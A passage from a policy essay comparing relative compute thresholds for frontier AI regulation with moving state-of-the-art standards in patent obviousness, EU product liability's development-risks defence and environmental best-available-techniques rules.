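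A model released with less compute than the leader stays in scope for less time. If it starts with a fraction f of the leader's compute, the formula becomes t = ln(f/k) / ln(r). B starts with a third of A's compute and would stay in scope for 9 or 10 months. C starts with 13 per cent and would leave after just over two months, barely enough time to write the first safety report.

Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model of 2023 at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, in December of that year. Grok 4, the new leader at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, came out 19 months later, in July 2025. By these rough estimates, Gemini 1.0 Ultra then had exactly a tenth of the leader's compute, which put it at the edge of the band. It would still have been covered if the statute said "at least a tenth", but not if it said "more than a tenth".

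Training compute grows much less evenly than in the formula. Transformer reports, citing Epoch AI, that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would have stayed at 5 × 10^25 FLOP for more than a year. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he did not expect a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. A run of that size would immediately double the threshold to 10^26 FLOP.

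### Kumar and Manning's forecast

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning estimated how many models fixed and relative thresholds would cover by the end of 2028. They used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes models that are, for example, widely cited, expensive to train or used by more than a million people a month. They fitted their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because models tend to be added to the database some months late.

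They began with the total compute that AI will use, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is an average of a historical rate of 6.3 and a more detailed forecast of 3.4, with weights they call subjective. They then assumed that 40 per cent of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the two years after that. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to past patterns. In a typical year, about 90 per cent of it goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The simulation drew models at random from each size range until the compute for that range ran out. They ran it 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

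| Median forecast (90 per cent interval) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models so far above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| All models so far above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models that year within one order of magnitude of the largest | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The rows differ partly because the fixed-threshold counts are cumulative, while the relative count restarts each January. If models stayed covered permanently, the 14 to 16 added each year would total about 60 by the end of 2028. A fairer comparison counts only the new models each year. Using the medians, about 22 new models pass 10^25 in 2025 and about 48 in 2028, so the yearly number roughly doubles, while the number covered by the relative threshold stays flat.

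The number of models near the leader stays flat because it depends on how the industry divides its compute, regardless of the total. In a simple calculation by Kumar and Manning, if the largest model takes half of a year's training compute, there is room for only about five average-sized models within a factor of ten of it, but if it takes a twentieth, there is room for about 56. When every developer's budget grows fivefold, every model's compute grows by the same factor, so the count doesn't change, even though all of the models may have crossed a fixed threshold.

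Much of the forecast's steadiness comes from drawing the largest model's share from the same range in every year from 2025 to 2028. Past counts varied more. In 2020, 7 models came within one order of magnitude of the largest, followed by 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. All four counts fall inside the simulation's 90 per cent intervals for those years, but the intervals are wide (5 to 34 for 2021). The relative count was still much steadier than the number of models above a fixed 10^23, which rose from 2 to 54 over the same four years.

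The number of models a relative rule would cover is less certain than whether that number would grow. A month later, Epoch AI made a rival forecast using a longer history from the same database. Epoch found a median of only three models a year with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and projected 11 a year by 2030. Its more extreme scenarios for 2030 were 3 and 56. This range would make it hard for a regulator to plan how many staff to hire for a relative rule.

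Later evidence supports the forecast for 10^25 better than the one for 10^26. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 and could not rule out another 22. At the 2024 pace of about two new models a month, the 33 would have grown to 45 by the end of the year, matching Kumar and Manning's median forecast. For 10^26, Kumar and Manning expected 24 models by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI expected about 30. Both forecasts may be too high, since Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 were below 10^26.

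With k = 0.1, the threshold for the mid-2025 list would have been 4.6 × 10^25, a tenth of the 4.6 × 10^26 estimated for Grok 3, the largest model on the list. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a figure, six are above that threshold: Grok 3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The last three exceed it by 13 per cent or less. Epoch AI calls its figure for Claude Sonnet 4 speculative, and its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average when it infers compute from benchmark scores. Errors of that size also matter at a fixed threshold, as the 22 uncertain models show. But a fixed threshold is a known number, whereas under a relative rule an error in the estimate for Grok 3 would move the threshold for every other model.

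## Patent law: what would have been obvious to a skilled person

Patent offices and courts have long compared inventions with a moving state of the art, and they do it without a formula. In 1851 the US Supreme Court struck down a patent on doorknobs made of clay or porcelain, because replacing the usual wood or metal took no more ingenuity than an ordinary mechanic in the trade possessed. Congress wrote this idea into the Patent Act a century later. Section 103 of the patent title in the U.S. Code, *Conditions for patentability; non-obvious subject matter*, now bars patents on anything that "would have been obvious" to "a person having ordinary skill in the art" before the effective filing date, normally the day the inventor first applied. Lawyers call this imaginary practitioner the skilled person. The invention is compared with the prior art, which is roughly everything already public on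 that date.

A rule of this kind can become harder to meet without any change in its wording. In *Graham v. John Deere Co. of Kansas City* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument that Congress had relaxed the requirement in 1952. It held that the standard had not changed but that technology had advanced, so anyone with a better mousetrap now "has a long path to tread before reaching the Patent Office".

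### From the prior art to a decision

The court in Graham also set out steps for examiners and judges to follow. They first establish what the prior art contains, how the claimed invention differs from it and how skilled an ordinary practitioner in the field was. They then decide whether that practitioner would have found the invention obvious. Commercial success, or other people's failure to solve the same problem, can serve as further evidence.

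Graham's invention was a clamp for plows that work rocky soil. In his earlier patented clamp, the shank (the long bar that carries the blade) sat between a hinge plate and a fixed upper plate. In the new one, he moved the shank below the hinge plate. The lower courts had found all the mechanical parts in the prior art, so the dispute was about their arrangement. Graham argued that the new position let the shank flex along its whole length and absorb shocks that used to break it. The court held the patent invalid, reasoning that a person of ordinary skill who wanted more flex would see that the shank had to come out from between the plates, and that the only other workable place was underneath.

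Many inventions combine things that already exist. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, used to require proof of a teaching, suggestion or motivation that would have led a skilled person to make the combination before finding such an invention obvious. A Harvard Law Review comment, *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), describes this test as an attempt to combat hindsight and make decisions predictable. The test led to questions about whether too many patents were being issued.

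The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the rigid version of the test in *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007). The patent covered an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor. Adjustable pedals and pedal sensors already existed, and Chevrolet had mounted sensors on the bracket that supports the pedal. An earlier design with the sensor in the footpad was known to chafe its wires, which gave an engineer a reason to put the sensor on a part that doesn't move. The court held that the combination was obvious. It reasoned, in passages reproduced in KEI's *A person of ordinary skill not an automaton*, that people in many fields seldom discuss obvious techniques in print, so a search for a published suggestion can miss them. This view of how engineers work is more realistic, but it gives the parties more to dispute.

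The EPO's *Problem-solution approach* gives examiners at the European Patent Office a more structured routine. They choose the closest prior art, the single earlier disclosure that offers the most promising starting point. They then define the technical problem the invention solves and ask whether the skilled person, starting from that disclosure, would have found the solution obvious. For Graham's clamp, the starting point might be his own earlier patent, and the problem might be how to make the shank absorb more shock. According to the EPO's *Determination of the closest prior art*, examiners assess that disclosure as a skilled person would have on the day before the application's filing or priority date, and must not let their knowledge of the application influence how they read it.

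### Why the moving standard is workable

Obviousness is always judged as of the application's own date. If two chemists file similar applications a year apart, a paper published in between counts against the second chemist but not the first. A court that hears a challenge ten years later still uses the original date. Later progress therefore cannot make an old invention obvious, whereas under the relative thresholds in the previous section, a model's status can change whenever a larger model appears.

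Examiners also work mainly from public material. European law calls the prior art "the state of the art", and Vigand, in *Does a technological black box constitute prior art in European patent law*, explains that it covers anything available to the public before filing, whether through writing, speech, use or otherwise. An old repair manual belongs to it just as much as last week's best laboratory result. A rival's secret notebook does not. (There are exceptions, such as certain patent applications that a rival has already filed but the office has not yet published.)

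An examiner can refuse a patent if the invention was obvious from a single document, and the applicant can't save the application by naming a supposedly closer one. The examiner therefore never has to identify the most advanced technique in the world. A mistake about the prior art for a plow clamp affects one patent, but misidentifying the leading AI model would move a relative threshold for every developer.

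The skilled person, too, is a fairly stable standard. The EPO's *Person skilled in the art* describes a practitioner of average knowledge and ability who can do routine experiments and has access to the whole state of the art. A researcher's brilliance doesn't raise that average, but once she publishes a result, every skilled person is presumed to have access to it.

Deciding each case separately lets the law cope with fields that nobody foresaw, but it takes a lot of work. Under the Patent Act of 1790, a board of three senior officials, including Thomas Jefferson as Secretary of State, examined inventions themselves. Jefferson later wrote that this took more time than they could spare, and the courts took over developing general rules. By the time of Graham, the Patent Office received almost 100,000 applications a year and had a backlog of more than 200,000. The court compared obviousness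 to negligence, which judges also decide case by case, but it complained of a "notorious difference" between the standards that examiners and courts applied.

### A product that nobody else could make

It is not always clear what counts as public. Mitsui Chemicals applied for a European patent on a sealing material for solar cells, and a competitor, Borealis, opposed it. The dispute concerned ENGAGE 8400, a polymer already on the market. The law firm GJE explains in *G 1/23 EPO Enlarged Board of Appeal shines a light on non-reproducible* that technical literature described the polymer, but its manufacturing method was secret, so nobody outside could reproduce it exactly. An EPO opinion from 1992 seemed to require that a skilled person be able to reproduce a product before its composition could count as prior art. Later decisions interpreted this requirement across a "relatively wide spectrum",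 according to a finding quoted in IPKat's *Non-reproducible commercial products are prior art (G1/23)* (2025). Some disregarded such a product entirely, while others disregarded only its composition.

The EPO's highest judicial body, the Enlarged Board of Appeal, rejected both readings in *G 0001/23* (2025). A chemist who wants to reproduce a polymer needs starting materials, and reproducing those takes other materials. Eventually she reaches something like crude oil or a chemical element, which she can obtain but not make. If products that nobody can reproduce were excluded from the state of the art, every material would be excluded, and the state of the art would be empty.

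The polymer therefore belonged to the state of the art, together with every property that analysis could have revealed, whether or not anyone had carried out the analysis. The EPO Enlarged Board of Appeal compared an unanalysed property to a publication in a library that no reader has ever borrowed. It also did not matter that a manufacturer might withdraw the product later, because examiners would otherwise have to predict how long it would stay available. The board treated any difficulty in reconstructing a withdrawn product as a problem of evidence. It left open whether a property counts if only an extravagantly expensive analysis could reveal it.

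Commercial AI models resemble the polymer in that customers can test what a model does while its developer keeps the training method and the amount of compute secret. On the board's reasoning, a model's benchmark performance would be public from the day of release, even if nobody had run the benchmark yet, but its training compute would not be. A relative definition based on compute therefore depends on facts that European patent law would exclude from the comparison.

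### Hindsight

Examiners and judges usually know the invention before they decide whether it was obvious. Even in Graham, the court started its reasoning from the usefulness of letting the shank flex, an advantage Graham had not mentioned to the Patent Office.

Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, tested how much knowing an invention affects judgments of whether it was obvious. Participants read about a page describing the prior art and a problem from a real patent dispute. Some groups saw only the problem, and others also saw the solution. In one scenario, the problem was how to teach baseball pitchers without individual coaching, and the patented solution was a ball with finger positions marked on it. In the other, the problem was how to give a fishing lure a salty taste, and the solution was to put salt in the plastic. For the baseball, 24 per cent of those who had not seen the solution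 thought one would be obvious, against 76 per cent of those who had. For the lure, the figures were 23 and 59 per cent. Explicit warnings about hindsight did not reduce the effect, and evidence such as commercial success did not eliminate it.

A teacher at Boston University tried a similar test on a law seminar. Patently-O's *Hindsight Bias* (2006) reports a difference in the same direction, but the class was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

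Mandel's experiment has weaknesses. Participants who had not seen the solution judged whether any solution would be obvious, while those who had seen it judged that particular one. The participants were also laypeople given a page of text, whereas a jury hears expert witnesses from both sides. The gap between the groups does not show which group was right. In the actual lawsuits, the judges who ruled on each patent split two against two.

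Critics published a further experiment in 2012, in which the problem was to design a cheap toothbrush that would clean as well as floss and an ultrasonic brush. Of the students who saw only the problem, 48 per cent thought a solution would be obvious, compared with 70 per cent of those who saw the answer. A third group saw four designs without learning which one the inventor had patented, and 38 per cent called the patented one obvious. In a fourth group, who wrote down their own ideas before seeing the designs, 58 per cent did. The critics suggested that hindsight may partly make up for a layperson's lack of technical skill. The evidence for this is thin, because the last two groups had fifty members each and 58 per cent is about halfway between the first two groups' results. The order of the designs may also have affected the answers, since 90 per cent of the third group called the first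 design obvious and 6 per cent the last.

*Patently Non-Obvious II* (Mandel 2007) proposed splitting the decision so that the person judging obviousness considers the problem before seeing the solution. This would reduce hindsight bias but leave the standard vague. *The Non-Obvious Problem* (Mandel) argues that the requirement is sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient because the law defines neither the size of the step an inventor must take nor the ordinary skill from which to measure it. KSR was the Supreme Court's eighth decision on the subject since 1952, according to *Another Missed Opportunity* (Mandel 2008), and the court still had not said how much ingenuity is enough. The word "match" in Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act leaves a similar gap, and half a century of patent cases gives little reason to expect courts to fill it quickly.

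### If the skilled person has an inventive machine

The skilled person is a stable standard only while average ability changes slowly, and Abbott argues in *Everything Is Obvious* that AI will change it greatly. Patent law assumes a skilled person who has limited knowledge and does not innovate, but researchers increasingly use machines that can invent. Once this is standard practice in a field, Abbott argues, the skilled person should be someone using such a machine, or just the machine. The machine could consider the entire prior art, and more inventions would be obvious to it than to a human. As machines improved, the standard for a patent would keep rising until innovation in general became obvious, which would end patents in their present form.

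Abbott sees the new standard's movement as one of its advantages, writing in *Dealing with the things machines invent* (2019) that it would "dynamically raise the current benchmark" to keep pace with real conditions. The patent scholarship blog Written Description explains in *Ryan Abbott on Machines as IP* (2017) that keeping the human standard would result in too many valid patents, because inventions that are routine for a machine would still look clever beside an average human's work.

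Written Description (2018) agrees that the obviousness standard should change when computers make inventing cheaper, but doubts that redefining the skilled person is the right way to change it. Few cases seem to depend on exactly how skilled that person is. If so, replacing the human with a machine might alter fewer decisions than Abbott expects, at least until the machine became far more capable than the human.

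The law also already includes part of the machine's advantage, because the skilled person has access to the whole prior art, which no human could read. A machine would add the ability to connect and test ideas. European examiners could take account of that ability gradually, because their skilled person has the normal means for routine work in the field. *Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach*, in the European patent attorneys' journal epi Information, discusses generative AI as a tool for the skilled person, which is a smaller step than replacing the person with a machine.

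Even if Abbott is right about where the standard is heading, the result may not be a failure of patent law. The court in Graham described the underlying problem as how to weed out inventions that people would have made and disclosed without the inducement of a patent. If a machine can find a new alloy in an afternoon, society may lose little by refusing a patent. The argument is weaker for medicines. A machine might find a promising molecule cheaply, but somebody still has to pay for clinical trials, and the obviousness test doesn't directly account for that expense.

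On 30 April 2024 the US patent office asked for views on fifteen questions about prior art, the skilled person and patentability, which WilmerHale summarises in *USPTO Requests Comments Regarding AI's Impact* (2024). Many people who commented on its inventorship guidance had urged it to look at obviousness, according to JD Supra's *USPTO Seeks Public Comment on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patentability* (2024).

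Jones Day's *USPTO Announces Request for Comments* (2024) discusses whether prior art must have a human author. A company could have a machine publish millions of chemical formulas that nobody reads. If these count as prior art, they could block later patents on the same compounds. The USPTO (2024) also announced a public listening session for 25 July. Neither the request nor the session changed the legal test, and section 103 still refers to a "person" of ordinary skill.

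### What a definition of frontier AI could borrow

A legislature could copy patent law's use of a fixed date, which Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act lacks. The rule would name a day, such as the day before a training run starts, and models released after that day would not affect the result. The legislature could also limit the comparison to released models and to results that outsiders can obtain. Developers and regulators would then have access to the same evidence, but a better model that a rival had kept in-house would not count.

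The average practitioner is less useful as a benchmark for a law on frontier AI, which is meant to identify the leaders. The law could still use this benchmark by covering any model beyond what an ordinary developer can build. One unusually large model would then barely change the threshold, but a regulator would have to define an ordinary developer's ability, and patent law has never defined ordinary skill precisely.

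Timing is the greater difficulty. A patent examiner compares a written description of the invention with what was public on a past date, but an AI developer needs to know its duties before training, when the model has no capabilities to compare with the state of the art.

Court proceedings can also last longer than an AI model stays near the state of the art. Graham received his patent in 1953. One appeals court upheld it in 1955, another held it invalid in 1964, and the Supreme Court settled the matter in 1966. If a threshold were set at one-tenth of the compute used for the current leading model, a model that leads today could fall below it in about 20 months.

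## Product liability: defects nobody could have discovered

Court delays do less harm in product liability cases. These disputes are often about what people could have known when the manufacturer sold the product, and that doesn't change while the case is pending.

An injured person has to show that the manufacturer was careless under ordinary negligence law, but not under strict liability. *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) introduced strict liability across what is now the EU. A claimant has to prove that she suffered damage, that the product was defective (less safe than people are entitled to expect) and that the defect caused the damage. If a kettle bursts because of a flaw in the metal, the manufacturer has to pay even if its quality control was excellent.

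European governments started discussing the directive around 1970, after the thalidomide scandal, in which a medicine for morning sickness caused severe birth defects. They disagreed about whether manufacturers should be liable for dangers that science had not yet discovered. *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), a judgment of the English Queen's Bench Division on infected blood, recounts the argument. The European Commission initially proposed making manufacturers liable for these dangers too. The Community's Economic and Social Committee warned in 1979 that insurance against them would be expensive and might inhibit innovation. Later that year, the Commission pointed out that without such liability, consumers would bear the risk of unknown dangers.

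The compromise was the development-risks defence in Article 7(e), which excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time. Any member state could leave the defence out of its law.

### What a manufacturer has to prove

Under Article 7(e), the relevant date is when the manufacturer put the product into circulation, so it is fixed, as in patent law. The manufacturer, which knows most about the product, bears the burden of proof. A scope rule for AI can likewise put the burden on the developer, as the EU AI Act does for models above its compute threshold.

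The EU's highest court explained the rest of the wording in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). British law excused a manufacturer if a producer of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The Commission argued that this turned strict liability back into negligence, because a company could avoid liability by showing that it had taken its industry's usual precautions.

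The European Court of Justice interpreted the directive much as the Commission did. The law presumes that a manufacturer was informed of the most advanced knowledge in any field, so what it actually knew and what its industry normally does are irrelevant. If no paint maker tests for a certain fume, but toxicologists who study aircraft sealants have published a way to detect it, a paint maker has no defence. Cost is also irrelevant, unlike in environmental rules based on available techniques.

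Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court before it ruled, thought that even an isolated expert opinion could make a risk foreseeable. The strictest tier in the Kalkar decision is similarly broad.

The one limit is that the knowledge must have been accessible. Tesauro compared an American study published in an international English-language journal with similar research by an academic in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a local journal that did not circulate outside the region. He thought it unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know of the Manchurian study. In his view, the state of knowledge covers information circulating in the scientific community, taking into account how far that information could realistically have spread. The court did not adopt his example, but it agreed that the knowledge must be accessible and left national courts to resolve any difficulties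 in interpreting that requirement.

The Manchurian journal would be a weaker excuse now that most journals are online and software can translate them in seconds. A manufacturer's exposure to liability can therefore grow as search tools improve, even without new research on its product.

Article 7(e) also distinguishes knowledge of a defect from knowledge that would "enable" its discovery. If a published test would have exposed the defect, the defence should fail even if nobody had run the test on that product. European patent law treats the unanalysed properties of a product on sale similarly.

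The Commission nevertheless lost its case against the United Kingdom. No British court had misapplied the defence, and the British statute required judges to interpret it in line with the directive.

### A known risk that nobody could detect

The claimants in the English blood case were 114 patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions given from March 1988 onwards. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but at first nobody had identified the virus, and for a time after that there was no test for it. Routine screening in the UK began only in September 1991.

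The blood authorities argued that the defence should apply because nobody could have discovered the infection in the particular bag that a patient received. The patients replied that the defect in the blood supply as a whole was well known, and Mr Justice Burton agreed with them. In conclusions reproduced in Legal Guide's *Product Liability II*, he held that once accessible information reveals a risk, a producer that keeps supplying the product does so at its own risk. The defence covers unknown risks, and the authorities' reading would have extended it to known ones. An occasional faulty item can qualify for the defence only until the problem that causes it becomes known.

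The choice between the two readings affected about two years of infections. In case a higher court disagreed with him, Burton found that the virus could be discovered in individual donations from 1 March 1990.

This result is hard on a blood service, which cannot stop supplying hospitals just because it lacks a test. Burton accepted this, but thought a producer in that position should take responsibility for the injuries, by insurance or otherwise. On this view, liability is partly meant to decide who pays for an accident that nobody could have prevented.

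He was equally strict about what counts as a defect. The authorities wanted him to consider whether they could have avoided the infections, but he refused. The public expected clean blood, and doctors who knew of the risk had rarely told their patients. A danger lowers the safety that people are entitled to expect only if the public knows about it and accepts it, as with alcohol.

The legal scholar Jane Stapleton argued in 1994 that, despite its language, the directive rarely imposed more than liability for negligence. Burton remarked that he had "confounded her pessimism", but he may have done so only in part. In *Wilkes v DePuy*, a 2016 case about hip implants, another English judge held that courts may sometimes consider whether a danger was avoidable when deciding whether a product is defective. That decision did not depend on the development-risks defence.

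### The new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", while the old directive continued only for products marketed before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched that day. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

The directive now treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and its recitals treat an AI developer as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. A bank, for example, could not use the directive to recover money lost through a model's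 bad advice.

The largest change to the defence is that a manufacturer may now have to answer for the state of knowledge "during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control", as well as when the product went on sale. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. For a chatbot that runs on its developer's own servers, that means until the developer shuts it down. The developer can therefore become responsible for a danger that nobody could have discovered at launch if research published a year later reveals it.

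Article 11 is somewhat ambiguous because it joins the two dates with "or". On a literal reading, a manufacturer might choose the earlier date and prove only that nobody could have found the defect at launch. But recital 52 mentions only the period of control, and the European Union explains elsewhere in the recitals that manufacturers should stay responsible because digital products remain under their control. A court is therefore more likely to require proof for the whole period.

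The directive also limits a related defence. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It can no longer do so if the defect came from software under its control or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

A product is not defective merely because a better one is available, now or later, so an AI model does not automatically become defective when a rival releases one with stronger safeguards. The rival's release may still show that a danger exists and that somebody knows how to find it, which is relevant to the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Liability therefore depends on the most advanced knowledge of dangers, and only indirectly on the performance of the best models.

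Claims will also be easier to bring. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they must presume that its product was defective. If the science is too complex for a claimant to prove a defect, she may have to show only that one is likely. The recitals give the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such complexity.

Recital 32 adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm the product causes. This is hard to reconcile with a defence for defects nobody could have discovered. Recitals help judges interpret a directive but do not override its articles, so an AI developer can still invoke Article 11, though the claimant will probably quote the recital in response.

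### Where the defence applies and how often it succeeds

Luxembourg and Finland had excluded the defence by the time of Burton's judgment. Spain excluded it only for food and medicines, and France only for products derived from the human body, such as blood.

The new directive allows states to keep such exceptions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. A new exception must cover only specific categories of products and be justified by a public interest. A government could therefore try to remove the defence for certain AI models, but it can no longer abolish it for all products.

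Most countries whose plans are known are keeping the defence. The law firm Covington (2025) lists Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Sweden and Slovakia, some with exceptions for particular sectors. Finland's draft still omits it. According to Baird (2026), the five countries with no known public progress on the directive by September were Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists the defence among the main points on which national drafts differ, and warns that differences between countries may lead claimants to shop for the most favourable court.

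Finland's long experience suggests that an economy can manage without the defence, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if Germany dropped it. A manufacturer that sells the same product across Europe is unlikely to cancel a research programme because of a stricter rule in one small market. The Spanish and French exceptions may be better evidence, because they remove the defence for medicines, food and blood, where an undiscovered danger can injure thousands of people and the defence would have protected manufacturers most.

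The Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research institute that studied the defence for the European Commission in 2004, found that manufacturers seldom pleaded it and very rarely succeeded. The best-known success was a 1999 Amsterdam case about a patient who had caught HIV from a transfusion. The court found the blood defective but accepted the defence because no test could have detected the virus in that donation, reasoning that Burton would have rejected.

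A low success rate doesn't prove that the defence is unimportant. Companies may settle the cases they expect to lose, and claimants' lawyers may turn down cases in which the danger was clearly unknown. Undiscoverable defects may also be rare. But the few reported judgments suggest that a manufacturer should not count on the defence once anything in print points to the danger.

### The American approach

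American courts, too, refuse to let an industry set its own standard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats had lost their coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Working radio receivers would have picked up the weather warnings, but most tug owners did not yet supply them. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. The case concerned equipment anyone could buy, so it did not settle who is liable when the danger is unknown.

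The New Jersey Supreme Court gave two answers within two years on whether manufacturers are liable for dangers nobody could have discovered. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), asbestos companies argued that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold their products without warnings. The court rejected this defence because manufacturers can spread the cost of injuries through their prices, and because liability gives them a reason to invest in safety research. It also doubted that a jury could sensibly decide what had been knowable decades earlier, since this depends partly on how much research the industry chose to fund. The last point also applies to AI, since more dangerous abilities will count as undiscoverable if developers spend little on looking for them.

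In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a girl's teeth had turned grey after she took an antibiotic as a small child. The same court now held that a manufacturer must warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about, given the information reasonably available when it sold the drug. The court confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances. But it required the manufacturer to prove that the information had not been available, which is close to the European position.

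The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, is more favorable to manufacturers. If an item departs from its intended design, as with a cracked bottle, the manufacturer is liable however careful it was. For faulty designs and missing warnings, it is liable only for foreseeable risks. According to the commentary, the injured person has to prove that the relevant manufacturing community knew or should have known of the risk. In Europe, the manufacturer has to prove that nobody in any field could have found it, so a person injured by an undiscovered danger could easily be compensated in Munich but not in Chicago.

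### An ability that only a rival had found

Suppose a company in Berlin releases a chatbot in January 2027. In March, a user gets it to work out how to override the dose limit on a common insulin pump, and a patient is badly hurt. In November 2026, a rival had used a new, secret test to discover that models of this kind could do this. No other test would have revealed the ability. The patient sues in Germany.

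She first has to prove that the chatbot was defective. The ability to analyse a pump's software may not be a defect, since security researchers need it. Her better argument is that people are entitled to expect a chatbot to refuse to help tamper with somebody's medical device. The user's wrongdoing does not reduce the developer's liability.

The developer then invokes the defence. The rival's result was the most advanced knowledge in the world, so the defence depends on whether that result was accessible. Burton suggested that the modern equivalent of the Manchurian journal might be unpublished research kept in a company's laboratory. He did not have to decide the point, but recital 52 of the new directive supports his view, since it refers to the most advanced knowledge "accessible". On that reading, the rival's evaluation does not count and the defence probably succeeds.

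It would fail if the rival had merely been more thorough. If the rival found the ability by giving the model more attempts or better tools, using methods that researchers had already published, then public knowledge was enough to discover the danger, even though the result was secret. The developer has to show that no published method would have revealed the ability, which is much harder than showing that nobody had published the result.

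The patient could also argue that the risk was known in a more general form. Developers know that users can talk chatbots out of their safeguards. Burton rejected the blood authorities' excuse that nobody knew which bag was infected, and the same reasoning would rule out a developer's excuse that nobody could have predicted which request would succeed. But this argument needs a limit. If it were enough to know that new models sometimes have unexpected abilities, every danger would count as known and the defence would never protect an AI developer. The doctors in the blood case knew of a particular infection, which is much more specific than knowing that a model might have unexpected abilities.

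If the rival publishes its test in June and a second patient is hurt in August, the developer is much more likely to be liable for the second injury, because the knowledge is accessible by then and the developer still controls the chatbot. In the first patient's case, a sensible court would disregard anything published after her injury, although the directive does not explicitly require this.

The disclosure rules cover only the parties to the lawsuit, so the rival's evaluation might never come to light. If the Berlin company had found the ability in its own tests, a court could order it to hand over the results, and it could then hardly claim that nobody could have discovered the danger. The outcome would be least certain if the rival had told a government testing institute or a private group of AI companies. A judge would have to decide whether that made the result accessible to a developer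 outside the group.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill the advocacy group drafted for American states, neither grants nor expressly excludes a development-risks defence. It classifies frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, and leaves courts to decide under each state's existing law whether a model is defective.

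Some of the bill's clauses would make the Berlin company's position harder. A developer could not use its model's unexpected behavior as a defense, and harmful outputs would count as the model's product whether or not anyone had foreseen them. Courts would apply the bill's criteria in light of the state of the art at the time of the conduct. But following the state of the art would not protect a developer that had fallen short of the bill's list of practices for human control, security and testing.

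Other clauses would help the developer. Much of that list concerns "reasonable" measures against "foreseeable" risks, and a developer is liable for failing to warn only if it knew or should have known of the danger. A company that did all the testing on the list and still missed the ability would have a good chance of winning in a state that follows the *Restatement*, but would probably lose in one that follows *Beshada*.

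The Future of Life Institute's definition covers a model if it can perform tasks in at least two areas of human thinking and could cause death, serious injury or major disruption of infrastructure when operating without meaningful human control. The definition is not relative to the frontier, so a model stays covered however many better models appear. The state of the art affects only whether the developer has to pay.

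## Environmental law: best available techniques

Courts in product liability cases consider the state of the art after somebody has been hurt, but environmental regulators have to apply it in advance, because a factory's owner needs to know how much pollution the law allows before ordering filters. In the EU, around 50,000 industrial installations need a permit that sets these limits, according to WECOOP's *Industrial Emissions Directive (IED)*. The permits have to reflect the "best available techniques", or BAT, for the industry concerned.

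The European Union's *Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Industrial Emissions Directive, defines each word of "best available techniques" separately. "Techniques" include both a plant's equipment and the way its operator designs, builds, maintains and runs the plant. A factory with an excellent filter can therefore still fall short if nobody cleans the filter.

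A technique is "available" if the industry could use it at full scale and at a viable cost, and the operator has reasonable access to it. It need not be made or used in the EU, so a filter in routine use in South Korea can count. A filter that has worked only in a university laboratory does not qualify. The directive classes a promising technique that nobody has developed commercially as "emerging".

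"Best" means most effective at protecting the environment as a whole, which since 2024 expressly includes the climate. Regulators therefore have to consider side effects. A wet scrubber, for example, washes pollutants out of exhaust gas but leaves dirty water that needs treatment.

This standard is close to the middle tier in the Kalkar decision, since a technique must be ready for practical use but need not be common. It mainly adds an explicit test of cost.

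### From a survey of factories to a permit

The rules for large combustion plants, mostly power stations, show how the process works. In 2011 the Commission began collecting information from governments, companies and environmental groups about the techniques plants used, how much they emitted and what the techniques cost. Under the current rules, companies give their commercial secrets to the Commission without having to show them to competitors. The Commission can share them with officials who have signed a confidentiality agreement, and everyone else normally sees anonymised figures.

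The Commission turns this material into a BAT reference document, a long technical survey of the industry. The most important part, the BAT conclusions, becomes binding once a committee of member states has voted on it and the Commission has adopted it as a decision. The Commission adopted the conclusions for the power stations in 2017.

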